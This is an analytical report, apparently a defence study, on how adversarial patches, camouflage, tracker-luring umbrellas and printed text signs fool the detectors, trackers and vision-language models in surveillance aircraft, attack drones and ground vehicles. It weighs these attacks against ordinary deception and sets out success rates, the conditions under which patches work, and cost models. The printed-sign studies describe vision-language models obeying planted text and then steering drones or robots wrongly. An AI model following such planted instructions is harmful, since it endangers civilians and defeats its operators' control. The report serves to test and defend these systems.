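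The printed patches did much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that at a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches made the detectors treat the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the patterns clearly and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues report that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible because the patches were meant to create false boxes on the patch and hide nearby objects. Splitting the Jeep's box in two does neither, and would be of little use to an enemy.

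Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets still produced many false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the pattern. The digital patches also worked when the team pasted them into the desert footage, so the scenery was not the cause. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false detections on the patches. The researchers suspected the lighting and, above all, the scale.

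Their patches were very sensitive to scale. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely, as did shrinking the image around it. The scale changed far more between the computer and the desert. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The team printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres across, making it about 40 times smaller relative to the vehicles around it. The team had used random resizing when computing one patch, but only between half and double size, and this did not improve the results.

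So the flights are good evidence that a carelessly prepared patch fails. They are weaker evidence about an enemy who computes the pattern at its real size, using pictures from its own drone. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited computing and engineering resources, used few resources to train their detectors and did not explore the options systematically. They conjecture that making a pattern that works in a wide range of conditions would remain very difficult even with much greater resources.

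### Real cars seen from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues prepared their attack much more carefully. They photographed a side street and a car park from above, then computed patches for each place, using 780 of the images for the street and 500 for the car park. They knew everything about the detector, a version of YOLO trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They printed the patches, placed some on car roofs and others on the ground around the cars, and filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above the street and from a drone 60 metres above the car park.

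They measured the detector's objectness score, its estimate that a box contains any object at all. Because they could not film exactly the same frame with and without a patch, they compared averages. The objectness score ratio (OSR) divides the mean score with the patch, *ŝ*, by the mean score without it, *s*:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean}(\hat{s})}{\text{mean}(s)}$$

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the street, the roof patches gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In the car park, they gave 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on the three cars. The ground patches, tested only in the street, gave 0.429 and 0.748.

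The ratio does not directly measure how often the detector missed a car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5, a ratio of 0.197 lowers the average score to 0.18, and the detector will usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.746, from the same experiment, lowers the average only to 0.67, which is still above the threshold, so that attack would often have failed.

The results show that printed patches can sometimes work from the air. The roof sheets were 1.19 metres long, almost exactly as wide as RAND's, so patch size alone doesn't explain the difference in results. Du and colleagues computed their patches for roughly the size, place and height at which the camera would see them. An enemy could do the same to protect a depot, but couldn't prepare for every road a moving truck might take. The study also covers only three cars, and thousands of consecutive video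 frames of the same car aren't independent trials.

For digital tests, Du and colleagues used a different measure, the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). It compares each of *N* detected cars with itself, in the same image, before and after the computer inserts the patch:

$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i-\hat{s}_i}{s_i}$$

A higher AORR or a lower OSR means a stronger attack, but the AORR is not simply 1 minus the OSR. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves another's at 0.5. The AORR is 44%, the average of 89% and zero. The OSR is 0.6 divided by 1.4, or 0.43, which looks like a 57% reduction. Because the two measures are calculated differently, comparing a digital AORR with an outdoor OSR does not show how much of the attack's effect was lost in printing.

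*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* uses both measures and concludes that the best placement depends on the setting. In its digital tests, patterns on the ground around the car gave an AORR of 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for patterns on the roof, but the roof patterns did better outdoors. The paper suggests this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, while small errors in position disturb a pattern on the ground.

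The paper's outdoor results come from Du and colleagues, not from a second experiment. Its table cites them and repeats their eleven values, and the totals of video frames also match. The reversal may also be partly due to the choice of measure. By mean average precision, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital tests, reducing the detector's score from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the ground pattern reduced it to 7.5%. A digital ranking of attacks may not hold outdoors, so an analyst should not use one to decide which attack to prepare for.

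Other researchers are more confident about patterns on the ground. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* that they can hide objects by altering only the surroundings, and that the attack transfers well between aerial detectors. If it transfers reliably outdoors, it would be most useful to an enemy protecting a fixed site, who has time to alter the ground and may not know which detector the aircraft uses.

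Adversarial camouflage covers most of the vehicle, so it fills more pixels than a patch and part of the pattern stays in view from every side. But it has to follow curves and leave the windows and wheels clear, and it takes longer to replace when the detector changes. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier work on such patterns for cars had used only simulators or toy cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* reports strong transfer, but on edited photographs rather than painted vehicles.

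### Comparing a patch with a plain sheet

A sheet on a car's roof hides the roof, whatever the sheet shows. Some of a patch's success may therefore come from covering the car rather than from the computed pattern. To separate the two effects, researchers use a size-matched control, a sheet of the same size in the same place without a computed pattern. The pattern's own contribution is the difference:

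$$\text{net success} = \text{success with the computed pattern} - \text{success with the control}$$

Shrestha and colleagues did this for every model they attacked, using an ordinary cargo marking as the control. Against the four detectors, their patches succeeded in only 3% to 7% of simulated cases, and the cargo marking alone succeeded in 1% to 5%. Depending on the detector and the patch, the marking accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of the apparent success. No patch beat the marking by more than 2.6 percentage points against any detector, even the one the researchers had full knowledge of.

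The pattern mattered much more for some segmentation models. One model missed the vehicle in 77% of cases with the printable patch and 17% with the control, a net success of 60 percentage points. These figures cover only the vehicles the model had found before the attack, which were 27% of the total. An object on the roof can also help a model. On a box truck, a plain grey square improved the match between the predicted and real outlines in 96% of cases, because the model had been missing part of the featureless roof.

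Controls also affect how to interpret the digital tests of cars. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, while the computed pattern lowered it to 6.0%. The random pattern thus produced nearly three quarters of the computed pattern's effect on precision, but only 40% of its effect on AORR. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the computed patterns, but its precision figures suggest that a random pattern is enough to cause most of it.

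Du and colleagues tested only computed patches outdoors. Their experiment shows that a patterned sheet can make a detector miss a car from 40 metres, but it doesn't show how much of that effect a plain sheet would have had. In their digital tests, random roof patterns had 41% of the computed patches' effect in the street and 58% in the car park, so a sheet without a computed pattern could have produced much of the outdoor effect too.

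If a plain sheet causes most of the drop in detection, the enemy doesn't need to know anything about the model, so keeping its weights secret will not help. The developer needs to train the detector on partly covered vehicles instead. If only the computed pattern works, keeping the weights secret and changing the model regularly are more useful.

### What a failed test can prove

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. A scale model can stand in for a real vehicle because an object a tenth of the size at a tenth of the distance covers the same number of pixels. They took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of lighting, with the patch present in one photograph of each pair. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height for a full-size vehicle fell within the range of their simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph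 from those 21 pairs, with or without the patch.

Zero successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 attempts, the bound is 13.3%. The researchers compare it with a simulated success rate of 12.1%, which appears in their text but in none of their results tables. Because 12.1% is below the bound, the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack. A patch that worked 12.1% of the time would still fail 21 times in a row in about one of every 15 such tests.

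Even that bound may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, photographed under different lighting. If the result depends mainly on position, the test is closer to seven attempts than 21, and the bound rises to about 35%. The test also used RetinaNet, a detector that the patch had fooled in only about 5% of all simulated cases. At that rate, the test had a one in three chance of showing no successes even if printing had not weakened the patch. The team could not run a physical test of segmentation, where the patch had been stronger, because the model outlined the toy vehicle well enough in only five of the 24 clean photographs.

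The patch had one success outside the main result, at the closest distance, which was equivalent to a height below the simulated range. It lowered a vehicle's score from 0.57 to 0.36, and the detector missed the vehicle. The researchers had a sound reason to exclude this pair, but it is consistent with patches working better at short range. They also warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, because toy cars under a fixed camera do not reproduce real paint, haze or aircraft movement.

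The bound falls to 3% with no successes in 100 independent attempts, and to 1% with none in 300. The attempts need to differ in vehicle, place, light and angle, because repeating the same scene adds little. RAND's 22 video sequences contain far more than 100 frames, but they show one main vehicle on one property.

Shrestha and colleagues also cite RAND's flights and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* as two independent signs that attacks weaken outside the computer. But that paper's outdoor data come from Du and colleagues, who concluded that physical attacks are a realistic threat. These studies include one clear outdoor failure, one partial outdoor success and one small, inconclusive test on models. The results are too mixed to show that a military detector is safe, which is a reason to test it with printed patterns.

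### The distances that matter in the three cases

The surveillance aircraft is the least exposed to patterns on vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues summarise 2020 work by Den Hollander and colleagues, which found that patches against an aerial detector work less well at longer viewing distances. In satellite images with 30 centimetres per pixel, a 2-metre panel on a truck is less than 7 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues consider an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching a target 250 kilometres away. Its line of sight is less than 2 degrees above the horizontal, so a flat roof panel 2 metres long would look at most about 6 centimetres tall. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need patterns the size of football fields, which are practical only for targets that rarely move.

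The lens matters as well as the distance. An aircraft 5 kilometres overhead with a long enough lens could cover 5 centimetres of ground per pixel and record as much of the pattern's detail as a small drone at 40 metres. That detail would make the enemy's pattern more likely to work, although haze, vibration and an unknown viewing angle would still reduce its effect. An analyst can usually give vehicle-sized patterns a low priority when each pixel covers 15 centimetres or more, but should test them when each pixel covers only a few centimetres. The analyst should also consider larger patterns around fixed sites.

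The attack drone flies close enough that patterns can work. Through the wide lens in the table, a 2-metre panel is about one pixel wide at a kilometre, 24 pixels at 60 metres and 71 at 20 metres. Du and colleagues measured strong effects at 40 and 60 metres, and the simulated attack was strongest below 30 metres. With a lens like this, patterns are a concern over roughly the last 100 metres, and a longer lens would extend that distance. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers those 100 metres in a little over three seconds.

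The pattern also looks continuously larger as the drone approaches. From 60 metres away, flying about 6 metres closer takes a fifth of a second and makes the pattern look 11% larger. A patch as fragile as RAND's might work for a few frames and then stop. A pattern computed for many sizes could work for longer, but it would probably be weaker at each one. The direction of approach matters too, because a drone that dives steeply sees the roof, while one that comes in low sees the front or side.

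The ground vehicle is exposed for most of its journey, at distances from a few metres to several tens of metres from the pattern. At 10 metres, a panel half a metre wide covers as many pixels as a 2-metre panel at 40 metres. The enemy can place the panel beside the track, knowing roughly how high the camera will be and which way it will face, and can photograph the scene beforehand from the same position. These conditions are close to those in which Du and colleagues succeeded from above, although their results do not give a success rate for a camera at ground level. Mud, rain and darkness can ruin the pattern, and its distance from the camera will change as the vehicle drives past.

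## Whether a fooled detector makes the mission fail

A printed panel that makes a detector miss a truck helps the enemy little if the detector finds the truck a second later, or if another sensor or an analyst finds it. Most research on adversarial attacks measures only the share of images in which the model errs. That share is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what happens to the mission.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong output a model-level failure. In a system-level failure, the whole vehicle breaks a functional or safety requirement, for example by hitting a pedestrian. The paper cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which some attacks fooled the model but caused no system-level failure, largely because the attackers had ignored physical facts such as how hard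 the vehicle can brake and where its sensors sit. The taxonomy draws on 21 papers that measured the effect on a whole vehicle, out of 9,748 found in a database search. Most of the others were excluded because of where they were published, so 21 is not a complete count, but evidence at this level is scarce.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues use a calculation to show how a very high success rate can still be too low. Suppose an attack hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames. The detector then finds it in one frame out of 100, which at 30 frames per second means one detection every 3.3 seconds. They consider that enough for good software to follow the vehicle accurately.

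A note to the calculation gives its two assumptions: the frame rate, and errors that are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. If *s* is the chance that the attack works in a single frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* frames is

$$P = 1 - s^{n}$$

With *s* at 99%, this gives about 60% after 3 seconds and almost 100% after a minute.

Real frames are not independent, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and a trained detector normally produces the same output for the same picture. If a pattern works from one angle in one light, it will probably keep working until conditions change. In the extreme case, the pattern fools the detector on every frame in 99 passes out of 100 and on no frames in the other pass. Its success rate per frame is 99%, but the chance of a detection during a pass is 1%, however long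 the pass lasts. The table compares this case with fully independent frames and with a case in between, where all the frames within one second give the same result but each second is an independent trial.

| Time in view | Every frame independent | Every second independent | Whole pass gives one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 60% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 minute | Almost 100% | 45% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 1% |

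An attack that succeeds on 99% of frames can therefore be nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on how long each run of missed frames lasts. A tester needs to record those durations because the success rate per frame doesn't show them.

A surveillance system with enough time can reduce the correlation by changing its view. An aircraft circling a truck from 5 kilometres away at 70 metres per second shifts its viewing direction by only about 2.4 degrees in 3 seconds, but it completes the circle in seven and a half minutes. It can also return when the sun has moved. Zhang and colleagues suggest getting more views from a single frame by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies, since a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at every size.

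The attack drone doesn't have time for this. It covers its last 100 metres in about 3.3 seconds, or 100 frames. If the pattern had a 99% chance of hiding the truck in each frame, the drone would have a 37% chance of never detecting it, even if the frames were independent. The drone also flies almost straight at the truck, so its viewing angle hardly changes, although the pattern grows in the image and may stop working as a result.

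One detection may not be enough for the drone either. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 50 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the drone needs repeated detections to steer towards it. A single detection may be enough if the truck is parked, because the drone can keep flying towards the same spot.

### What a tracker can and can't repair

A tracker that is already following a truck can keep following it through a few missed detections by predicting where it should appear next. A pattern that fools the detector for half a second may therefore have no effect on the mission. If the pattern fools the detector for longer than the tracker's time limit, the tracker drops the truck, and the detector has to find it again.

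Trackers are less helpful when the truck was hidden from the start. To avoid false alarms, designers often require several detections close together before the software reports a new object. Suppose the rule is three detections within five frames, and an attack hides the truck in 99% of frames, independently in each frame. The software then has only about a 1% chance of reporting the truck during a whole minute, although the chance of at least one detection is almost 100%. RAND's conclusion depends on software that can link single detections several seconds apart. This is easy on an empty desert road, but in traffic the software would have to work out which of many vehicles 50 metres further on is the same truck.

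Without the rule, a detector that reports a nonexistent truck in one frame out of 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms per hour. With the rule, it would raise about one every 1,500 hours if the errors were independent. But these errors are correlated too, since a shed that looks like a truck in one frame will look like one in the next.

An attacker can also exploit the tracker. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used patterned umbrellas to draw drones towards the person they were following. These drones usually follow someone from within about 20 metres. The user marks the person in one frame, and the tracker draws a box around them in every later frame. The drone's software treats a shrinking box as a sign that the person has moved away, and flies the drone closer.

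The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around only part of the umbrella. The drone then approaches until that part looks as big as the whole person did at the start. If *d*₀ is the original distance, the new one is

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

Here *r* is the length of the box as a fraction of the umbrella's length, and *λ* is the umbrella's length divided by the person's. If the umbrella and the person are equally long and the box covers half the umbrella's length, a drone that started 12 metres away comes within 6 metres. The researchers computed some patterns so that the box would shrink again as the drone got closer.

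The researchers first attacked trackers they had full knowledge of. On one of these, the attack scored 51% on a demanding image-by-image measure. In a physical test with the same tracker, it brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances. The image score understated the effect because each error changed the camera's next image. For safety, a person carried the drone along the ground as the tracker's output required, instead of letting it fly. The researchers also report a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, but the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials met the criterion before they began.

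Next they flew three commercial drones without knowing what models they contained, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

The researchers chose 9 metres because a net gun can capture a drone at that range, and they captured the Mini 4 Pro this way. With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and zero crashes don't rule out a crash rate of up to 26%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state.

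Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. The failure of the others is a partial control, suggesting that an umbrella alone isn't enough. It also shows how uncertain transfer is. The successful pattern averaged only 18% in digital tests between known trackers, which would have been a poor guide to what happened in flight. The researchers could buy the drones and try several umbrellas on them. An enemy can do the same if an army uses commercial drones, but not if the enemy has only seen the drone from below.

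The team also tested software that checks whether a track looks plausible. One check, which examines how the box moves and changes shape, raised an alarm in 61% of cases against the standard version of the attack, but in only 3% after the researchers recomputed the pattern to pass it. Another compares the tracker's output with a separate detector and an estimate of the person's posture. It still raised an alarm in 52% of cases after the researchers adapted the attack, but an ordinary umbrella set it off in 66%, so an operator could not have relied on its alarms. These tests were digital, and the attacker had full knowledge of the trackers.

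The result applies more closely to a small surveillance drone that follows a person at short range than to the attack drone, which is supposed to reach its target. It does not carry over directly to the attack drone, but it is evidence that a printed pattern can disturb the tracker of an unknown commercial product in flight when the camera is close enough to see the pattern clearly.

### Several sensors can fail together

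A second type of sensor is a stronger check than more frames from the same camera. A printed patch that fools a camera doesn't change a radar image or stop the truck's radio from transmitting. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and that a system with several would probably defeat them. An enemy can still combine methods, for example by adding radar reflectors and switching off its radios.

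How much extra sensors help depends on the rule for combining their readings. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss a launcher 10% of the time, independently of one another. If the system reports a launcher whenever at least two sensors detect one, it misses 2.8% of launchers. Now suppose an adversarial pattern makes the camera miss every launcher. Both remaining sensors then have to detect the launcher, so the system misses 19%, almost twice as many as the radar would miss alone.

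The system could instead report a launcher whenever any sensor detects one. With the camera blinded, it would miss only 1% of launchers. But if each sensor gives a false alarm 5% of the time, this rule gives false alarms 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the majority vote. In RAND's scenario, the asset may be visible to only one of the three sensors, so a majority vote would reject the one correct reading.

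These figures also assume that the sensors fail independently, which they may not. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fatal accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a laser scanner, a radar and a camera. According to the researchers' reading of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the woman correctly, and the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact, so a majority vote among the sensors would have failed.

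Zhang and colleagues infer from the sequence of events that Uber's software acted on individual sensors' detections as they arrived, instead of combining them by vote. The accident is evidence that one unusual object can confuse several sensors at once, but it doesn't show how well a careful fusion system would have handled their readings.

The software also deleted the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed its label for her, because it then treated her as a new object. It changed the label at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. It never built up enough history to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and the NTSB reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

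Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military fusion system maintain a list of the objects around it and match each new detection to that list, regardless of the detection's label. Without this, an attacker could use a pattern that made a truck's label alternate between "truck" and "building", which could reset the track whenever the label changed, even if the detector found something in every frame. A test that counts only missed objects would not reveal this weakness.

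But keeping the history makes the system depend on correct matching. If the software attaches a civilian car's detections to a truck's track, the car gets the truck's label. Fusion also needs accurate clocks, according to the Norwegian work on the THeMIS vehicle.

### What human reviewers never see

In RAND's scenario, people review only the positive detections. They can reject a shed labelled as a launcher, but they never see a launcher that a pattern has hidden from the detector, so hiring more reviewers would not help find it.

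An enemy that causes false alarms also gives the defender examples of its attack, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers can train on these immediately. The defender gets no such examples from an attack that hides objects unless someone finds a missed object by other means.

Analysts can look for objects the detector missed by checking some of the unflagged video. Suppose one in 2,000 unflagged clips contains a hidden launcher, and analysts check 100 random clips a day. They will come across one every 20 days on average, and have about a 30% chance of seeing one in the first week. They also have to recognise the launcher, which may be hard if the enemy has used a net as well as a pattern.

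Retraining a model in a day makes little difference if nobody notices the attack for two months. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people monitor the models for patterns of failure. Targeted checks should find missed objects sooner than random checks. Analysts can look at places where another source has reported a vehicle, or where the radar and the camera disagree.

Human review has limits even when the error is a false positive. Reviewers who have rejected 200 alerts in a row because they showed sheds may reject the next one too quickly, and those who trust the detector may accept its label without looking closely. The presence of a person doesn't guarantee a correction, as with the human operator in Uber's test car, so a military planner should measure how often reviewers correct the detector under a realistic workload.

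### Printed text and models that can read

Some developers now give part of the reviewer's job to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. In CloudTrack, a search system for drones, an ordinary detector finds candidate objects and a vision-language model determines which one fits a written description. Other systems use such a model to decide what a vehicle should do next. These models can read signs, so an attacker can feed them text by placing it in the camera's view.

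*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs carrying short, readable messages. The method repeatedly showed the target model a scene with a different message or colour scheme and kept the versions that worked, without needing the model's gradients or weights. The paper calls this black-box, but the attacker can query the target model and knows its task and written instructions. An enemy would have this knowledge of a public model in a commercial product, but might not have it for a military one.

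In their most complete test, run in a flight simulator, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, although its height, angle and lighting kept changing. The frames did not fail independently, because the same sign stayed in view and kept influencing the model's answers.

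The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. They photographed the scene from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and counted how often the model told the robot to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
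| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

These figures count commands based on photographs, not collisions. The InternVL result is weaker evidence than it looks because that model gave the wrong command in 17% of cases anyway. The comparison scene also had no sign, so the result does not separate the effect of the message from the effect of adding an object. GPT-4o's explanations are better evidence that the message mattered. One of them mentioned the risk of a collision and then gave the sign as a reason to move forward.

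Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, found lower success rates. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked three models where a robot arm should put an item. A printed note on the table gave a conflicting instruction. The notes succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. No arm moved in these trials. They used the same 20 notes on all three models, whereas Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked on their target, which may explain much of the difference.

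The researchers ran 1,800 attack trials on each model, but these were only 180 combinations of photograph and command, each repeated ten times. The settings they used make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the repetitions add little evidence about new scenes. Counting neighbouring video frames as separate tests has the same problem.

More detailed commands did not protect the models. When the command gave the full sorting rule, the notes succeeded in 41% of trials with Gemini, compared with 21% when it only named the destination. Simple defences worked much better. Software that covered all text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack, and a warning in the model's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. However, covering all text would also make a ground vehicle miss signs that warn of mines.

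In *Extended to Reality* (2026), an attacker wrote text on real objects, placed them according to directions from a model, and photographed the scene again. Outdoor scenes were the hardest to attack, probably because of uncontrolled light and more complex surroundings, but the text still misled the models in 43% to 50% of cases. The test covered 216 frames and did not include a moving robot.

None of these experiments used a military system, and GPT-4o is already an old model. The experiments still show that an attacker may need much less technical preparation when the perception system can read text. Letters large enough for a person to read also survive distance and printing better than a finely computed pattern. An analyst therefore has to find out whether a vision-language model contributes to the decision, and whether text in the scene can change the commands it sends to the machine.

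### What counts as failure in the three cases

The surveillance aircraft's mission fails if the commander doesn't learn about the launcher in time to act. If the launcher stays in one place for an hour, the detector can miss it for 50 minutes and the mission can still succeed. If the launcher leaves after five minutes, a much less reliable pattern may protect it. The analyst should therefore measure the chance that the detector raises an alert and a reviewer confirms it before the deadline.

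The aircraft's mission also fails if its reports lead to an attack on civilians. Suppose it sees 10,000 civilian vehicles and 10 launchers in a week, finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the civilian vehicles. The reviewers receive 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones. If an adversarial attack raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, they receive 100 false alerts. If they wrongly confirm 2% of false alerts, they would approve two civilian vehicles a week as targets, up from one every five weeks.

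An enemy might cause such errors deliberately. Burbano and colleagues added text to a civilian car in simulated images so that CloudTrack would mistake it for the police car that the system was searching for. This succeeded in over 90% of cases with GPT-4o, which never made the mistake without the text. The same method could lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle if nobody checked the result.

What the attack drone does after losing its chosen target matters as much as losing it. Suppose a pattern makes 30 out of 100 drones lose a truck in the last few seconds. If they all turn away or crash in an empty field, the attacker has wasted 30 drones. If they search for the nearest similar object and a third of them find a civilian car, the pattern has caused ten attacks on civilians. The detector's error rate is the same in both cases. Drones can also kill the wrong people without any adversarial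 attack, as in the strike on the apartment building near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

A test of the drone should include civilian vehicles and people near the target, and should record where the drone ends up. A drone that breaks off its attack whenever its tracker becomes uncertain will harm fewer civilians, but an enemy can then protect a truck merely by making the tracker uncertain. The army has to decide how many failed attacks it will accept to reduce harm to civilians.

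For the ground vehicle, a missed obstacle becomes a failure only if the miss lasts until the vehicle is too close to stop. Suppose the vehicle drives at 5 metres per second, can normally detect a log from 30 metres and needs 5 metres to stop. A pattern that hides the log until the vehicle is 10 metres away fools the detector for four seconds without causing a collision. A pattern that works only over the last 10 metres fools it for two seconds, but will cause a collision if the vehicle has not stored its earlier detection of the log.

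Stopping is usually safe for a civilian car, but an enemy may want a supply vehicle to stop on an exposed track. A false obstacle can then make the mission fail without damaging the vehicle. The most serious errors involve people. The vehicle may fail to recognise a villager on the track and run them over, or it may report a farmer with a long tool as an armed fighter. If a remote operator or a weapon acts on that report, a single false positive can kill someone, even if the supplies arrive on time.

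## Whether ordinary deception would do the same job for less

An enemy can hide a truck from a detector without computing an adversarial pattern. It can repaint the truck, cover it with a net, park it in a barn, raise smoke, set up dummies or jam the radio link. Armies did all of this before neural networks existed, and much of it works against human observers too. A computed pattern is worth using only if it protects more trucks, or protects them for longer, and the gain justifies the extra effort and expense.

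### The enemy's options

Public accounts rarely give prices for these methods, so the table compares costs only roughly.

| Method | Cost | Knowledge needed | Reliability | How the defender adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | High at first, for images, a proxy model and tests; then printing or paint | The weights, or enough to build a good proxy | Uncertain until tried on a real sensor | Retrains or changes the model |
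| Unusual or civilian paint | Paint and labour | At most a guess at the training images | Uncertain; a thermal camera may not show it | Retrains once it has pictures |
| Nets and buildings | Low, but the vehicle may have to stay put | None | Good while the cover is complete | Uses another sensor or waits for the vehicle to move |
| Smoke | Low per use, but it lasts only minutes | When the attack is coming | Good if it blocks what the sensor measures | Waits or uses another sensor |
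| Decoys | Low to moderate for each dummy | Which objects the defender attacks | Depends on realism; can fool people | Learns to recognise the dummies |
| Jamming | Equipment and a trained crew | The radio link, not the model | Good against remote control, useless against a detector on board | Changes the link or lets the drone guide itself |

Retraining helps if the sensor still records the vehicle in an unfamiliar form, but not if a wall or a thick net hides it completely, because the image then contains nothing for the model to learn from.

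An enemy hiding a launcher from a distant surveillance aircraft will therefore usually prefer a barn or a net, which also hides it from the analysts. A truck on an open road has neither, so the realistic alternatives to a computed pattern against an attack drone are smoke and ordinary paint. Jamming is less useful against the drone, which may be guiding itself because jamming has already cut its link. An enemy who only wants to stop the ground vehicle can dig a ditch.

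The cheapest method isn't always the best buy. Let *N* be the number of trucks, *T* the weeks until the defender adapts, *Δ* the fall in a truck's weekly chance of destruction, and *V* the value of a truck and its load. If a method costs *F* to develop and *c* to apply to each truck, its net benefit is

$$B = N\,T\,\Delta\,V - (F + cN)$$

Suppose a loaded truck is worth $30,000. Ordinary paint costs $200 per truck and lowers the weekly risk by 1 percentage point for eight weeks. A computed pattern costs $500,000 to develop and $1,000 per truck, and lowers the risk by 3 points for the same period. With 100 trucks, the net benefit is $220,000 for ordinary paint and $120,000 for the computed pattern. The pattern is the better choice above 125 trucks. But if it transfers poorly and lowers the risk by only 1.5 points, the enemy needs more than 1,250 trucks to justify it. The threshold is also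 1,250 if the pattern keeps its full effect but the defender adapts to both methods in two weeks instead of eight.

### Disguising a voice

The RAND study compared a computed attack with cruder methods in an audio experiment. In the scenario, Blue intercepts radio messages and uses a neural network to identify the speaker from a list of known voices. Red wants to defeat the network while keeping the message understandable to its own listener.

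Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. Their computed attack adds static too faint for a person to notice, and in one demonstration it made software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". They compared the attack with three changes that need no knowledge of the network: louder static, a weaker signal, and a lower sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second).

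| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – |
| Weaker signal | 75% | 7 |
| Computed attack | 70% | 12 |
| Added static | 56% | 26 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% | 50 |

The lower sampling rate did about four times as much damage as the computed attack. Even a 10% cut degraded identification significantly, and people couldn't hear the difference.

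The comparison put the computed attack at a disadvantage, however, because it was designed to fool software that transcribes speech and the RAND team tested it on software that identifies speakers. The team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time against transcription software, with about a minute of computing for each second of sound. An attack computed against the speaker model might have beaten the crude methods. The experiment shows that a sophisticated attack aimed at the wrong model can do worse than a simple change, which is a risk for an enemy who doesn't know which model it faces.

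The crude changes were also easier to spot. When the researchers reduced each recording to two summary numbers and plotted them, the clips with static, a weaker signal or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups. The computed clips were much harder to tell from untouched ones. Blue could easily counter the most damaging change by converting every recording to the lowest sampling rate before analysing it.

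Sending the clips by radio removed much of the computed attack's advantage. The received sound had so much static that the transcription software failed even on unaltered clips, so Red would not have needed an attack in that test. Newer attacks played from a loudspeaker to a microphone have worked in 70% to 100% of tests, but typically in a quiet room with the two next to each other.

### Reflectors on a radar image

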